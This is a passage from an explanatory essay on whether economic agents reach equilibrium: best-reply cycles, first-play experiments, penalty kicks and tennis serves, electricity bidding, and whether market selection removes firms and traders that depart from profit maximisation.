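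This is also why the two results don't conflict. Carlsson and van Damme assume one kind of doubt, in which independent errors make the other player's reading as likely to be higher as lower, and find that it always selects the same action. Weinstein and Yildiz let the kind of doubt vary and find, for each action, a kind that selects it. Both results imply that usually only one action survives. Yildiz describes a situation with several rationalizable actions as lying on a border between situations that have one each, like a reading of exactly one half in the attack game. An analyst who assumes common knowledge in a model often puts the players on such a border unintentionally.

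Ruling out all but one action may still do little to help an observer predict what a player will do. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. The noise that Carlsson and van Damme used need not narrow the choice in this game. Yildiz finds another small change in beliefs that leaves each player with one action for every reading, but that action flips at every second step along the scale of possible readings, and the steps can be arbitrarily small. An observer would therefore need implausibly exact knowledge of the readings to predict the players' actions.

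The strength of the structure theorem depends on what counts as a small change, as Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge. In the message example, θ had only a one-half chance of being 0.4 before anyone learned anything, which is far from certain. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris (1997) instead required the probabilities at that earlier stage to stay close to the original game. Under their definition, nearby games can select holding off at θ = 0.4 but not attacking. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this is the right test when players started from known probabilities and then received private information. But they think that many real situations have no such starting point, and that people simply arrive with beliefs, including vague ones about others' beliefs.

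In those situations, they argue, an analyst can rely only on predictions that hold for every rationalizable action, and choosing one equilibrium over another adds no reliable predictions. Applied to the market, this would still predict an output of 40 with two firms, but with three it would establish only that no firm sells more than 60.

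## Do people and firms come to play the equilibrium?

With three firms in the example market, reasoning about rivals doesn't rule out any choice between 0 and 60. But firms that compete every week can also watch what the others do and adjust. If adjustment reliably led to the equilibrium, we could use the equilibrium to predict how rivals eventually behave, even in games where nobody could have worked it out in advance. Whether it does seems to depend mostly on the game's structure, how much practice the players get, and how much they can gain from that practice.

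### Learning that goes in circles

A simple way to adjust is to make the best reply to whatever the others did last time. In the two-firm market this moves the firms toward the equilibrium output of 40, because each firm's reply is half as far from 40 as its rival's last output.

With three firms, the same rule can fail. Suppose each firm sells 20 units this week. The best reply to two rivals who sell a total of 40 is 40, so next week all three sell 40 and the price falls to zero. The best reply to rivals who sell a total of 80 is 20, so the week after that all three go back to 20. They alternate between the two outputs forever and never reach the equilibrium output of 30. Each firm earns 1,200 in the weeks when all three sell 20 and nothing in the other weeks, an average of 600, when it would earn 900 every week at the equilibrium. The failure comes from the way the firms learn, because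 they could reach the equilibrium by taking turns to adjust or by moving only halfway towards the best reply each week.

In matching pennies, the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. The only equilibrium is for each to show heads half the time at random, and players who simply respond to each other's last move never reach it. If both show heads, the second player does better by switching to tails. The first then switches to tails, the second goes back to heads, and the first follows, completing a best-reply cycle.

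Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, worked out how common such cycles are among all two-player games. They varied the number of moves each player has and the correlation between the players' payoffs. At a correlation of −1, the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. At zero, the two players' payoffs are unrelated.

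When two players each have two moves, there are 16 possible arrangements of best replies, because each player has a best reply to each of the other's moves. In two of the 16, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, the best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies, so one random game in eight has a cycle. Among random zero-sum games, the share rises to one in three, because a cycle appears whenever one player's two highest payoffs are in diagonally opposite cells of the two-by-two table, and two of the six possible pairs of cells are diagonal.

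Larger games have more cycles. When each player has 30 possible moves and payoffs are uncorrelated, 84% of games have at least one cycle, and 36% have no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. A cycle is almost certain when a game is both large and competitive. Pangallo and colleagues found that only 2.7% of games had no cycles when each player had 10 possible moves and the payoff correlation was −0.7.

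A game can have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium, and where play ends up then depends on where it starts. Pangallo and colleagues therefore score each game by comparing the number of moves a player has in cycles with the number of pure equilibria. The score roughly estimates the chance that best replies never settle. A game with one two-move cycle and one equilibrium scores 2/3, and the uncorrelated games with 30 moves average 0.70.

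Real players learn in less mechanical ways, so Pangallo and colleagues also simulated six other learning rules. Under reinforcement learning, players repeat moves that worked well before. Under fictitious play, they make the best reply to the opponent's whole record of moves instead of the last one. Under another rule, players predict the opponent's next adjustment and try to respond in advance. Across 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, the simple score accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in how often play under each rule failed to settle. When play didn't settle, it was usually chaotic and rarely followed the cycle itself, which makes it hard for even a clever opponent to forecast.

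The match is imperfect partly because some replies are almost as good as the best one. If a player's second-best reply yields 15 and the best yields 16, a learner with a long memory may choose the second-best, and this small mistake can move play out of the cycle and into an equilibrium.

Real games may also differ from random ones, as they may for elimination. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method with work in ecology by Robert May, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists have spent decades asking how they differ from random ones. It is less clear that markets and elections have any stability to explain.

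Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that if two players use fictitious play in a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the overall frequencies of their moves approach an equilibrium. The same holds for any learning rules that leave both players without regret, meaning that in the long run neither would have done noticeably better by always making the same move.

In matching pennies, the first player wins a round if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. A player has no regret if always showing the same side would not have won noticeably more rounds. If neither player has regrets, both must show heads about half the time. Suppose the second player shows heads 60% of the time. The first player could have won 60% of rounds by always showing heads, so a first player without regret must win about that often or more. The second player then wins at most about 40% of rounds, but could have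 won at least half by always showing the side the first player showed less often, and so has regrets. The same reasoning rules out any other clearly uneven split by either player.

This result is about average play, and the players' actual choices can keep changing from round to round. Under fictitious play in matching pennies, players choose heads and tails in longer and longer runs, so an opponent who noticed could win most rounds. The result also depends on the game being zero-sum. The example market isn't, because both firms would earn more if both sold less.

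### What people do the first time

Many important contests happen only once, or under conditions that have changed since the last time, so players have little to learn from. The best-known experiment on such first encounters is the guessing game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel 1995). Groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13.

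Iterated elimination solves this game, but it takes infinitely many steps. The average can't be above 100, so the target, which is two-thirds of the average, can't be above 67. If nobody names a number above 67, the target can't be above 44. The same reasoning then lowers the limit to 30, and so on toward 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

Nobody played the equilibrium in the first round. The average number chosen was about 37, so the target was about 24, and anyone who had played the equilibrium would have lost. This contradicts the popular lesson that whoever departs from the equilibrium does worse.

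Nagel explained the choices with a model that economists now call level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random or picks a number that stands out, such as 50. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, about two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, about 22, and so on. Nearly half of the first-round choices were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth reflected higher levels. The number closest to the target was a level-2 choice, so about a quarter of the players came close to the best reply to their actual opponents.

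People seem to start from a guess about what others will do and improve on it, rather than eliminate bad choices and give up early. A good test comes from three of Nagel's groups, where the target was four-thirds of the average. No number is dominated in that version, so elimination can't begin. The choices still gathered around 67 and 89, which are one and two steps up from 50.

Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the numbers on the blackboard after each one. In the four groups that aimed for two-thirds of the average, the median choice started between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. In the groups that aimed for half the average, more than half the players chose a number below 1 in the last round, though only three of the 48 chose 0. Nagel found no sign that players reasoned more deeply as the rounds went on. Throughout, they most often reasoned two steps from the previous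 round's average, and their numbers fell because that average fell.

Her data fit a simpler kind of learning. A player who had aimed too high usually aimed lower next time, relative to the last average, and one who had aimed too low usually aimed higher. On average, 73% of the adjustments after a losing round went in the direction this rule predicts. Play reached the equilibrium faster in the four-thirds version, where 100 was the best choice from the second round on and 68% of players chose it in the fourth. In the other versions, players moved toward the equilibrium of 0, although 0 was not the best choice in any round.

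The guessing game rewards little besides being one step ahead, so it may exaggerate this sort of reasoning. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) used 200 two-player games with random payoffs and three actions per player. They recruited 550 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each play 15 games without learning the results. They then compared rules for predicting the most popular action in each game.

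A random guess would correctly predict the typical first move a third of the time. Predicting an action that belongs to a pure equilibrium was right in 57% of the games, while predicting the level-1 action was right in 87%. The level-1 action is the one with the highest average payoff across the opponent's three actions, so it is the best choice against an opponent who picks each action with equal probability. A player can find it without looking at the opponent's payoffs.

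The equilibrium rule was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it gave little basis for a prediction in games with no pure equilibrium, and predictions in games with several required a guess between them. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* reports that, in the same data, people often made the equilibrium choice when they needed only one or two rounds of elimination to find it, but did so much less often when they needed three or more.

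Fudenberg and Liang improved the level-1 rule to 92% by assuming that people are somewhat cautious. They got this idea from earlier laboratory games where the level-1 rule had failed. In one, 51% of players took an action that yielded 47, 51 or 28, and only 30% took one that yielded 43, 91 or 11, though the second had the higher average. In all nine of these earlier games, the popular action was also part of a pure equilibrium, so they can't separate caution from equilibrium reasoning. The better predictions in the random games give caution some independent support.

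People do take account of the other side when they have an obvious reason to. Fudenberg and Liang used an algorithm to design 200 more games in which the level-1 rule was expected to do badly. In one, the first action pays 90, 30 or 45, depending on what the opponent does, the second pays 80, 55 or 37, and the third pays 30, 5 or 70. The level-1 rule predicts the second action because it has the highest average payoff, about 57 against 55 for the first. But the game is the same for both players, and if both choose the first action, each gets 90 and neither gains by switching. Across these games, the level-1 rule was right only 36% of the time, hardly better than chance. A rule that predicted the equilibrium both players prefer to every other equilibrium, where there was one, was right 65% of the time.

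How well equilibrium predicts first moves therefore depends heavily on who picks the games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by covering as many kinds of small game as they could. They collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games in which each player had two actions.

Their example game shows what a participant can gain from a second step of reasoning, which is to consider the opponent's payoffs. The participant chooses between A, which pays 17 or 30, and B, which pays 34 or 15, depending on the opponent's action. If the opponent's two actions are equally likely, B is better by only one point on average. But the action that makes A pay 30 and B pay 15 never gives the opponent more than the other action, and sometimes gives less. A participant who notices this expects 34 from B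 and only 17 from A.

Zhu and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose an action the better it looks, but don't always choose the best one. If A looks better than B by d points, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−ηd)).

The number η measures how reliably a person picks the better action. If η is 0.2, for instance, someone who sees a gap of one point picks the better action 55% of the time, and someone who sees a gap of 17 picks it 97% of the time. (This leaves out caution, which their model also includes.)

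On a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same choices gets 100%, Nash equilibrium got 22% and a model of cautious level-1 players who make errors got 82%. These scores measure how well each theory predicts choices, so 22% is not the share of games in which people played the equilibrium. Part of the gap arises because Nash equilibrium leaves no room for error. A theory that predicts everyone will choose B loses marks if only 70% do, even though it picked the more popular action.

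Allowing the error rate to vary from game to game and assuming that players think two steps ahead raised the score to 96%. People made more errors when, for example, a game required more steps of reasoning or its two actions were hard to compare. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people also took longer on the complicated games and felt less sure of their choices. People's errors are therefore fairly predictable, and a rival who knows which games people find hard could profit from those errors.

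We can't learn much from these studies about games like matching pennies, because Zhu and colleagues left out every game without a pure equilibrium. The players also had little reason to try hard, since they received $2 for taking part and a bonus of at most 50 cents, which depended on one of the 20 games they played.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes play the same game many times for far higher stakes, and some of those games have only a mixed equilibrium. In a penalty kick, the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same moment as the kicker. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalties from professional football in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). Most kickers have a side to which they shoot more naturally, and the share of kicks that scored depended on both players' choices:

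| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

We can find the equilibrium from these four numbers. If the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side 42% of the time, a kick to either side scores 79.6% of the time, so the kicker has no reason to prefer one. If the goalkeeper dives there more often, the kicker should always shoot to the stronger side, and if less often, always to the weaker side. Similarly, the goalkeeper has no reason to prefer a side if the kicker shoots to the weaker side 38.5% of the time. In Palacios-Huerta's data, goalkeepers dived to the weaker side 42.3% of the time and kickers shot there 40.0% of the time.

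In any mixed equilibrium, each action a player uses has the same expected payoff, so the theory can't predict which way a kicker will shoot on any single penalty. The kicker may shoot left because of a hunch or the wind, and loses nothing by it as long as the goalkeeper can't predict the choice.

Against a goalkeeper who plays the equilibrium, a kicker scores 79.6% of the time however often they shoot to each side. The frequency matters only because goalkeepers may notice and respond. A kicker who used each side half the time would score 75.6% against a goalkeeper who responded by always diving to the weaker side. A kicker who always shot to the stronger side would drop to 69.9%. But if kickers used the weaker side 40% of the time instead of the equilibrium 38.5%, a goalkeeper who knew this could lower their scoring rate by only half a percentage point. Competition therefore gives players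 little reason to correct such small errors.

Palacios-Huerta also tested 42 players individually, each involved in at least 30 penalties. The tests rejected equal success rates on the two sides about as often as would be expected by chance if the rates were equal. Most of the players also mixed their choices without a detectable pattern, which people in laboratories find hard. A kicker's equal success rates are mainly evidence about goalkeepers, because the goalkeepers' choices make the two sides equally good for the kicker.

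Few players take enough penalties to be tested individually, so researchers often have to pool players who differ in skill. *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (2002), by Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose, works out which predictions still hold when players are pooled. One is that kickers should shoot down the middle more often than goalkeepers stay there. In 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues, about one kick in six went down the middle, while goalkeepers stayed there about one time in forty. Overall, the paper's tests could not reject the hypothesis that players were choosing optimally.

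Failing to reject the theory with a few hundred penalty kicks is weak evidence for it, because a sample that small could easily miss moderate departures. Tennis provides far larger samples. In equilibrium, a server should win the same share of points whether serving to the receiver's left or right. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (2023), by Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders, tested this with nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 professional matches. It showed that earlier studies' tests were not valid for samples this large and developed a new one. Men's results fitted the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Among both men and women, higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium.

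An earlier study of tennis, *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) by Mark Walker and John Wooders, also found equal winning rates, but top players switched the direction of their serves slightly too often to be random. Even the best human randomisers seem to leave small patterns that a patient opponent could use.

These athletes may have close to the best conditions for reaching equilibrium. The game is nearly zero-sum and has only a few actions, and the players have practised it since childhood against opponents who punish mistakes at once. American football coaches were long reluctant to try for a first down on fourth down, which suggests that being a professional isn't enough without that feedback.

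### Electricity markets

Testing whether firms play an equilibrium is hard because researchers seldom know a firm's costs or what else it could have done. Electricity markets are an exception, because power stations submit formal bids and engineers can estimate fairly accurately what it costs each station to produce another unit of power.

*Just Starting Out* (2018), by Ulrich Doraszelski, Gregory Lewis and Ariel Pakes, follows the first six years of a British electricity market, an unusual chance to watch a market from the start. The grid has to keep its frequency close to 50 cycles per second, so its operator pays power stations to stand ready to raise or lower their output at short notice. The market opened in November 2005 and let stations set their own prices for this service.

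At first the firms knew little about demand or how their rivals would price, and their prices fluctuated a lot. Prices took about three and a half years to settle at a level consistent with equilibrium. Until then, models in which firms learn from their rivals' past behavior predicted prices better than an equilibrium model did.

This is good evidence that firms can learn to play an equilibrium, and that learning may take them a long time. The firms in this market met the same rivals month after month. If new competitors or new technology had changed the market every couple of years, the firms might never have finished learning, or behaved as equilibrium predicts.

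In Texas's spot market for electricity, which opened in 2001, some firms came close to the equilibrium and others stayed far from it. Every hour, each firm submitted a schedule of how much power it would sell at each price. Firms with more power to sell had a reason to hold some back, because each extra unit they offered lowered the price of the rest. In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008), Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used data on bids and costs to work out the schedule that would have earned each firm the most, and compared it with the one the firm submitted.

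Firms with a lot of electricity to sell came close to the profit-maximising schedule. Small firms submitted schedules that were much too steep, meaning they required too large a rise in price before they would sell more electricity. As a result, they often missed profitable sales. These small firms were unlikely to be exercising market power, because a small firm has less influence over the price than a large one and so has less reason to withhold electricity.

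Hortaçsu, Fernando Luco and colleagues returned to this market in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019). They estimated how deeply each firm reasoned, using a relative of the level-k model in which each firm believes that its rivals reason less deeply than it does. Larger firms reasoned more deeply, and depth of reasoning also depended on the managers' education. Some firms' bids stayed far from the equilibrium. Small firms' bids kept cheap power off the market, so a merger that put their plants under more skilful bidders could make production more efficient, despite leaving fewer competitors.

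Size may matter because bidding well takes skilled traders and good information about rivals, which cost roughly the same however much power a firm has to sell. The extra profit easily covers this expense for a large firm, but a small firm may have lost less by bidding badly than it would have spent learning to bid well.

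## Does competition remove those who act differently?

The small electricity firms in Texas may have had little reason to learn to bid well, but according to an older argument in economics, a market can end up full of good bidders even if nobody learns. Firms that lose money eventually close, whatever their managers believe, and the survivors are those whose conduct happened to suit the market. Economists call this market selection. It could narrow what rivals do even if none of them thinks about the others, but how much depends on how bad a choice has to be to put a firm out of business.

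### Survival without reasoning

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that when the future is uncertain, the goal of maximising profit doesn't always determine which plan a firm should choose. Each plan has a range of possible results, and one plan may have both a higher average profit and a larger risk of loss than another. Alchian therefore set aside how firms decide and asked which ones survive.

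Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Travellers on the other roads soon run out of petrol, so everyone still moving is on that one. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict this without knowing anything about the travellers, and someone who saw only the survivors might think they had planned well. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded there can move again, and the traffic shifts to that road even though no one has changed route.

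This prediction is about the traffic as a whole, since any one driver could still take any road out of the city. Under this kind of selection, actors have the same feasible options but can survive taking fewer of them.

The condition for surviving is also fairly mild. A firm needs only positive profits, which Alchian complained economists had confused with maximum profits. It earns them by doing better than its actual competitors, who may also perform poorly.

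A firm's long life doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen after a thousand. (The chance of going n tosses without a tie is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of n, so a hundred times as many tosses makes the chance only ten times smaller.) We can't tell whether a century-old firm has lasted because of good management unless we know how many firms started out with it.

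Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that firms prosper and expand if they happen to act as a profit maximiser would, while other firms shrink unless outsiders keep putting money in. In his view, economists may therefore assume that firms maximise profit, even if no manager has ever tried to.

That claim goes well beyond Alchian's. It requires some firms to maximise profit already, since selection can only preserve conduct that some firm has tried. It also requires success to last. The economist Sidney Winter objected that a firm that finds the best policy by chance, without knowing why it works, may not repeat it, and that other firms can't easily copy what nobody understands. Finally, competition must be strong enough to eliminate firms that are good but not the best.

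### Budget limits and random traders

In 1962 Gary Becker extended the argument to shoppers, who, unlike firms, don't go out of business. Suppose a shopper has $40 to divide between onions and everything else, and picks at random among all the ways of spending it. At $1 an onion she could buy anything from 0 to 40, and buys 20 on average. At $2 she buys 10 on average. Demand falls as the price rises, as it does in standard theory, even though the shopper has no preferences. For firms, Becker relied on the fact that they can't run losses forever. A higher price lets more firms, using a wider range of methods, cover their costs.

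Becker used this to defend standard theory, arguing that its predictions would hold even if its psychology were wrong. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues that it supports a different conclusion. If budgets and bankruptcy produce the result on their own, the assumption of rational choice is unnecessary, and economists should explain markets by their institutions. Under other institutions, the same people choosing at random would produce different patterns.

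But Becker had not removed rationality entirely. In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) recalls that Israel Kirzner, an Austrian-school economist, objected that Becker still assumed consumers take prices as given. In Kirzner's view, the price of onions rises from $1 to $2 only when people notice an opportunity and act on it. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six later experiments in which economists nonetheless followed Becker in using random choice as an alternative to rational choice.

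Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid and an ask meet. A buyer's program could not bid more than the item was worth to it, and a seller's could not ask less than the item's cost. With only this restriction, the programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

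If a buyer values an item at 10 and a seller can make it for 4, their trade creates a gain of 6. Within that range, the price only affects how they split the gain, so random prices don't reduce the total by themselves. The total falls when a good trade doesn't happen or a poor one takes its place. The restriction prevents the worst cases, in which the item costs more to make than the buyer thinks it is worth.

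The restriction is arguably a form of rationality itself, because many real buyers have enough cash to overpay and refrain mostly out of judgement. An efficient market also need not be in equilibrium. The random traders' prices can stay scattered, so individuals may do badly even when the market as a whole does well.

Still, these results count against inferring from a market's regularity that the people in it have no choice. Becker's shopper may buy any number of onions she can afford. Total purchases don't show this freedom because thousands of other shoppers are choosing too, and their differences cancel out.

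### How far can a firm stray?

We can calculate how harsh selection is in the example market, where the price is 120 minus total output and extra units cost nothing to make. Suppose each firm must pay a fixed cost of 800 to stay open, and its rivals sell their equilibrium outputs. A firm's slack is the amount of profit it can lose by departing from its best reply and still survive. This equals its highest attainable profit before the fixed cost, minus 800.

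| Firms in the market | Equilibrium output of each | Slack | Survivable outputs | Rationalizable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2,800 | about 7 to 113 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 800 | about 12 to 68 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 20 to 40 | 0 to 60 |
| 4 | 24 | none (a loss of 224) | none | 0 to 60 |

A firm that sells d units more or less than its best reply loses d² in profit, so it can deviate by up to the square root of its slack, the profit it can afford to lose. With three firms, each has a slack of 100 and can deviate by up to 10 units. An owner who chooses to sell 25 units instead of 30, to give everyone Fridays off, gives up 25 of that 100 in profit.

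The third firm's arrival widens the range of rationalizable outputs but cuts the outputs at which a firm can survive to a band 20 units wide. For example, a firm can have a good reason to sell 50 units and still go bankrupt as a result.

Four firms can't all cover their costs at the equilibrium, but they could all survive by selling less. If each sold only 15, the price would be 60 and each would earn 900 before fixed costs, which is enough to cover them. This would take considerable restraint, because any one firm would gain by selling more. Five firms could not survive even with perfect restraint, because the whole market can earn at most 3,600 and their fixed costs total 4,000.

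Whether a firm survives also depends on what its rivals do, often more than on what it does itself. If its rivals together sell more than about 63 units, the firm cannot survive at any level of output. In the three-firm market, the two rivals together sell 60 units at equilibrium, only about 3 below that limit.

Suppose one of the three raises its output from 30 to 38. The price drops to 22. The aggressive firm earns 836, which is less than before but enough to stay open. Its two rivals earn 660 each, which is not enough. If both of them adjust until each is making its best reply, they still earn only about 747. At least one has to close despite maximising its profit, while the firm that gave up profit survives. Mark Schaffer made the general point in *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989) that where a firm is large enough to hurt its rivals, survival depends on relative profit,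 and a firm can improve its relative position by accepting a loss if its rivals lose more. Friedman's argument suits a market of many small firms much better than a market of three.

### Badly run firms that stay open

Firms in the same line of business differ widely in productivity, which should not happen if selection is severe, since the worst would be gone. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one. A plant that is ahead one year is usually still ahead the next.

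More recent American figures are similar. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cindy Cunningham, Lucia Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes official statistics that compare plants in the same industry by output per hour of work. A plant at the 75th percentile produces more than twice as much per hour as one at the 25th. Part of that gap comes from better machinery, which output per hour doesn't adjust for.

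Economists usually measure output in dollars, so a plant that can charge more because its customers are loyal looks more productive. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) by studying simple products, such as ice and concrete, for which they could count physical units. They still found large differences in productivity between plants. Efficient plants were more likely to survive, but so were plants facing strong demand, and one advantage could make up for a lack of the other.

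Selection does occur, and it is stronger where customers can switch suppliers. Ready-mixed concrete hardens in the truck, so each town is more or less its own market. Syverson's *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004) compared places where construction is dense, and builders can choose among many nearby plants, with places where it is sparse. The least productive plants were missing from the dense markets, which raised average productivity and narrowed the spread.

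*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, 2007) used interviews with managers to score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as whether the firm tracked its output and whether it dealt with people who performed badly. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more likely to survive. Every country had a long tail of very badly managed firms. Such firms were more common where competition was weak and where families had handed the firm to the eldest son.

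A correlation like this can't show that competition improves management, since good management might itself drive rivals away or attract them. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015), by Bloom, Van Reenen, Carol Propper and Stephan Seiler, gets around this problem by using election results to study English public hospitals. Governments are reluctant to close a hospital in a constituency they might lose, so places with close elections have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. The paper estimates that one extra rival nearby raises a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and increases the survival rate of heart-attack patients.

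The rival in that case did not need to put anyone out of business. Something similar happened to the iron-ore mines around the Great Lakes in the early 1980s, when cheap Brazilian ore reached their customers. James Schmitz (2005) found that output per hour, after years of little change, roughly doubled within the decade, mostly because surviving mines abandoned old rules about who could do which job. Much of the gain came from the threat of closing, though economists often credit such gains to closures themselves. The increase also shows how much slack the mines had, and that miners and managers had been using it for something they valued.

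Owners can also run firms badly without knowing it. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to a randomly chosen group of large Indian textile plants, and productivity at those plants rose by 17% in a year. Many owners had not heard of the recommended practices or had doubted that they would be profitable. Competition had not forced them to improve, partly because tariffs kept imports out, and partly because owners trusted only relatives to run a plant, so even a well-managed firm grew no faster than the family did. This is close to what Winter feared, because better practices existed but had no means of spreading.

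Competition seems to remove the least productive firms, and it removes more of them where customers can switch easily. Some of the surviving firms still need twice the inputs of others to produce the same output, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any firm that departs from the best reply is bound to lose.

### Which traders lose their money?

Selection should work best in financial markets, because a trader who is wrong loses money directly to one who is right. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this holds. Their main result concerns complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible event and so can bet on any disagreement about the future.

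Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks the coin is fair. Both save the same share of their wealth every round and divide the savings between bets on heads and tails according to their beliefs, which is the best plan for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. After heads, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After tails, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Over many tosses, the ratio typically grows by about 2% a toss, which compounds to more than 20,000-fold after 500 tosses. No single round ruins Bob, but his share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero.

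Now suppose that Ann saves 95% of her wealth each round and Bob saves 98%. Bob's thrift gives him an advantage of about 3% a round, which is more than Ann gains from being right, so her share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. Blume and Easley prove that in complete markets, long-run survival depends only on how accurate a trader's beliefs are and how patiently the trader saves. Taste for risk, for example, has no effect. Among equally patient traders, those who learn by Bayes' rule (revising their probabilities as evidence comes in) survive if they gave the truth some chance to begin with. They do better the fewer unknowns they have to estimate, because they make smaller mistakes while learning. In later work, Blume and Easley show that meeting the conditions for survival doesn't guarantee it.

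The result fails when markets are incomplete. If nobody will take a bet on the coin, Ann's knowledge earns her nothing. Someone who wrongly fears a disastrous year, and can't buy insurance against it, saves more than a neighbour with accurate beliefs and may end up richer. Taste for risk then matters again, and people with false beliefs can survive indefinitely and keep influencing prices. Real markets are incomplete in most of the ways that concern a business, which can't buy insurance against a rival's new product or a bad choice of chief executive.

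Another limit, as the economist Norman observes, is that these results take the true path of the economy as given. The coin in the example lands heads 60% of the time whatever anyone bets. But when rivals interact, a firm's beliefs are about its rivals, whose output depends partly on their beliefs about the firm, so which beliefs are accurate can change as the mistaken firms disappear.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found that selection favours firms that maximise profit, but that the market's long-run behaviour need not match models in which every firm does so. They point out that prices change as firms grow, which changes the conditions for making a profit. If prices stayed fixed, profitable firms would simply grow and unprofitable ones shrink. Friedman may therefore have been right about which firms selection favours, but that would not be enough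 to justify the equilibrium he wanted to defend.

### Can aims other than profit survive?

The departures from the best reply discussed so far were mistakes, but an owner may also depart from it on purpose, for example to pay workers more or to avoid polluting a river. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on economics and AI, argued in a 2019 essay that as a market approaches perfect competition, producers lose their profits, then their slack, and finally their freedom of action, because they must give up anything not strictly needed to compete.

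The example market illustrates his point. If the fixed cost is 100 instead of 800, the market has room for eleven firms. Each sells 10 at a price of 10 and earns exactly 100, which just covers its fixed cost. An owner who sold 9 in order to close early on Fridays would go out of business.

Mowshowitz adds that markets can be worse than this, because firms that entered in the hope of future profits and can't easily leave may all lose money for years. He thinks this has happened to ride-hailing companies and some airlines. The four firms with fixed costs of 800, losing 224 each, are in the same position. Which firms survive then depends largely on which have the most money to cover their losses, the exception Friedman allowed for.

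He doesn't think most of life resembles this. Perfect competition requires identical products, full information and free entry, and he thinks few markets come close. He also doubts that such a state could last where shocks occur, because people with no slack stop maintaining things and raising children, and the next shock brings the system down. He worries more that people expect perfect competition and give up everything else before anyone has forced them to.

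The eleven firms have no slack only because they are identical. If one has a fixed cost of 60 while the others pay 100, it has a slack of 40 and can stray by about 6 units. Syverson reports productivity gaps wide enough to imply that many owners have this kind of slack. Firms can also escape competition by merging, as the payment companies X.com and PayPal did in 2000 after an exhausting fight for the same customers.

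Customers and workers have aims as well. If enough buyers will pay extra for clean production, keeping the river clean is part of the best reply, and if good people accept lower pay to work somewhere decent, decency lowers costs. *Evolution & Freedom* argues more generally that markets supply whatever people demand, so competition need not lead everyone to maximise money. The essay compares this to the peacock's tail, which evolved because peahens preferred it and which the author sees as a kind of freedom. This is a good reply to the claim that competition destroys all value, but it offers little help to an owner whose aim no customer shares.

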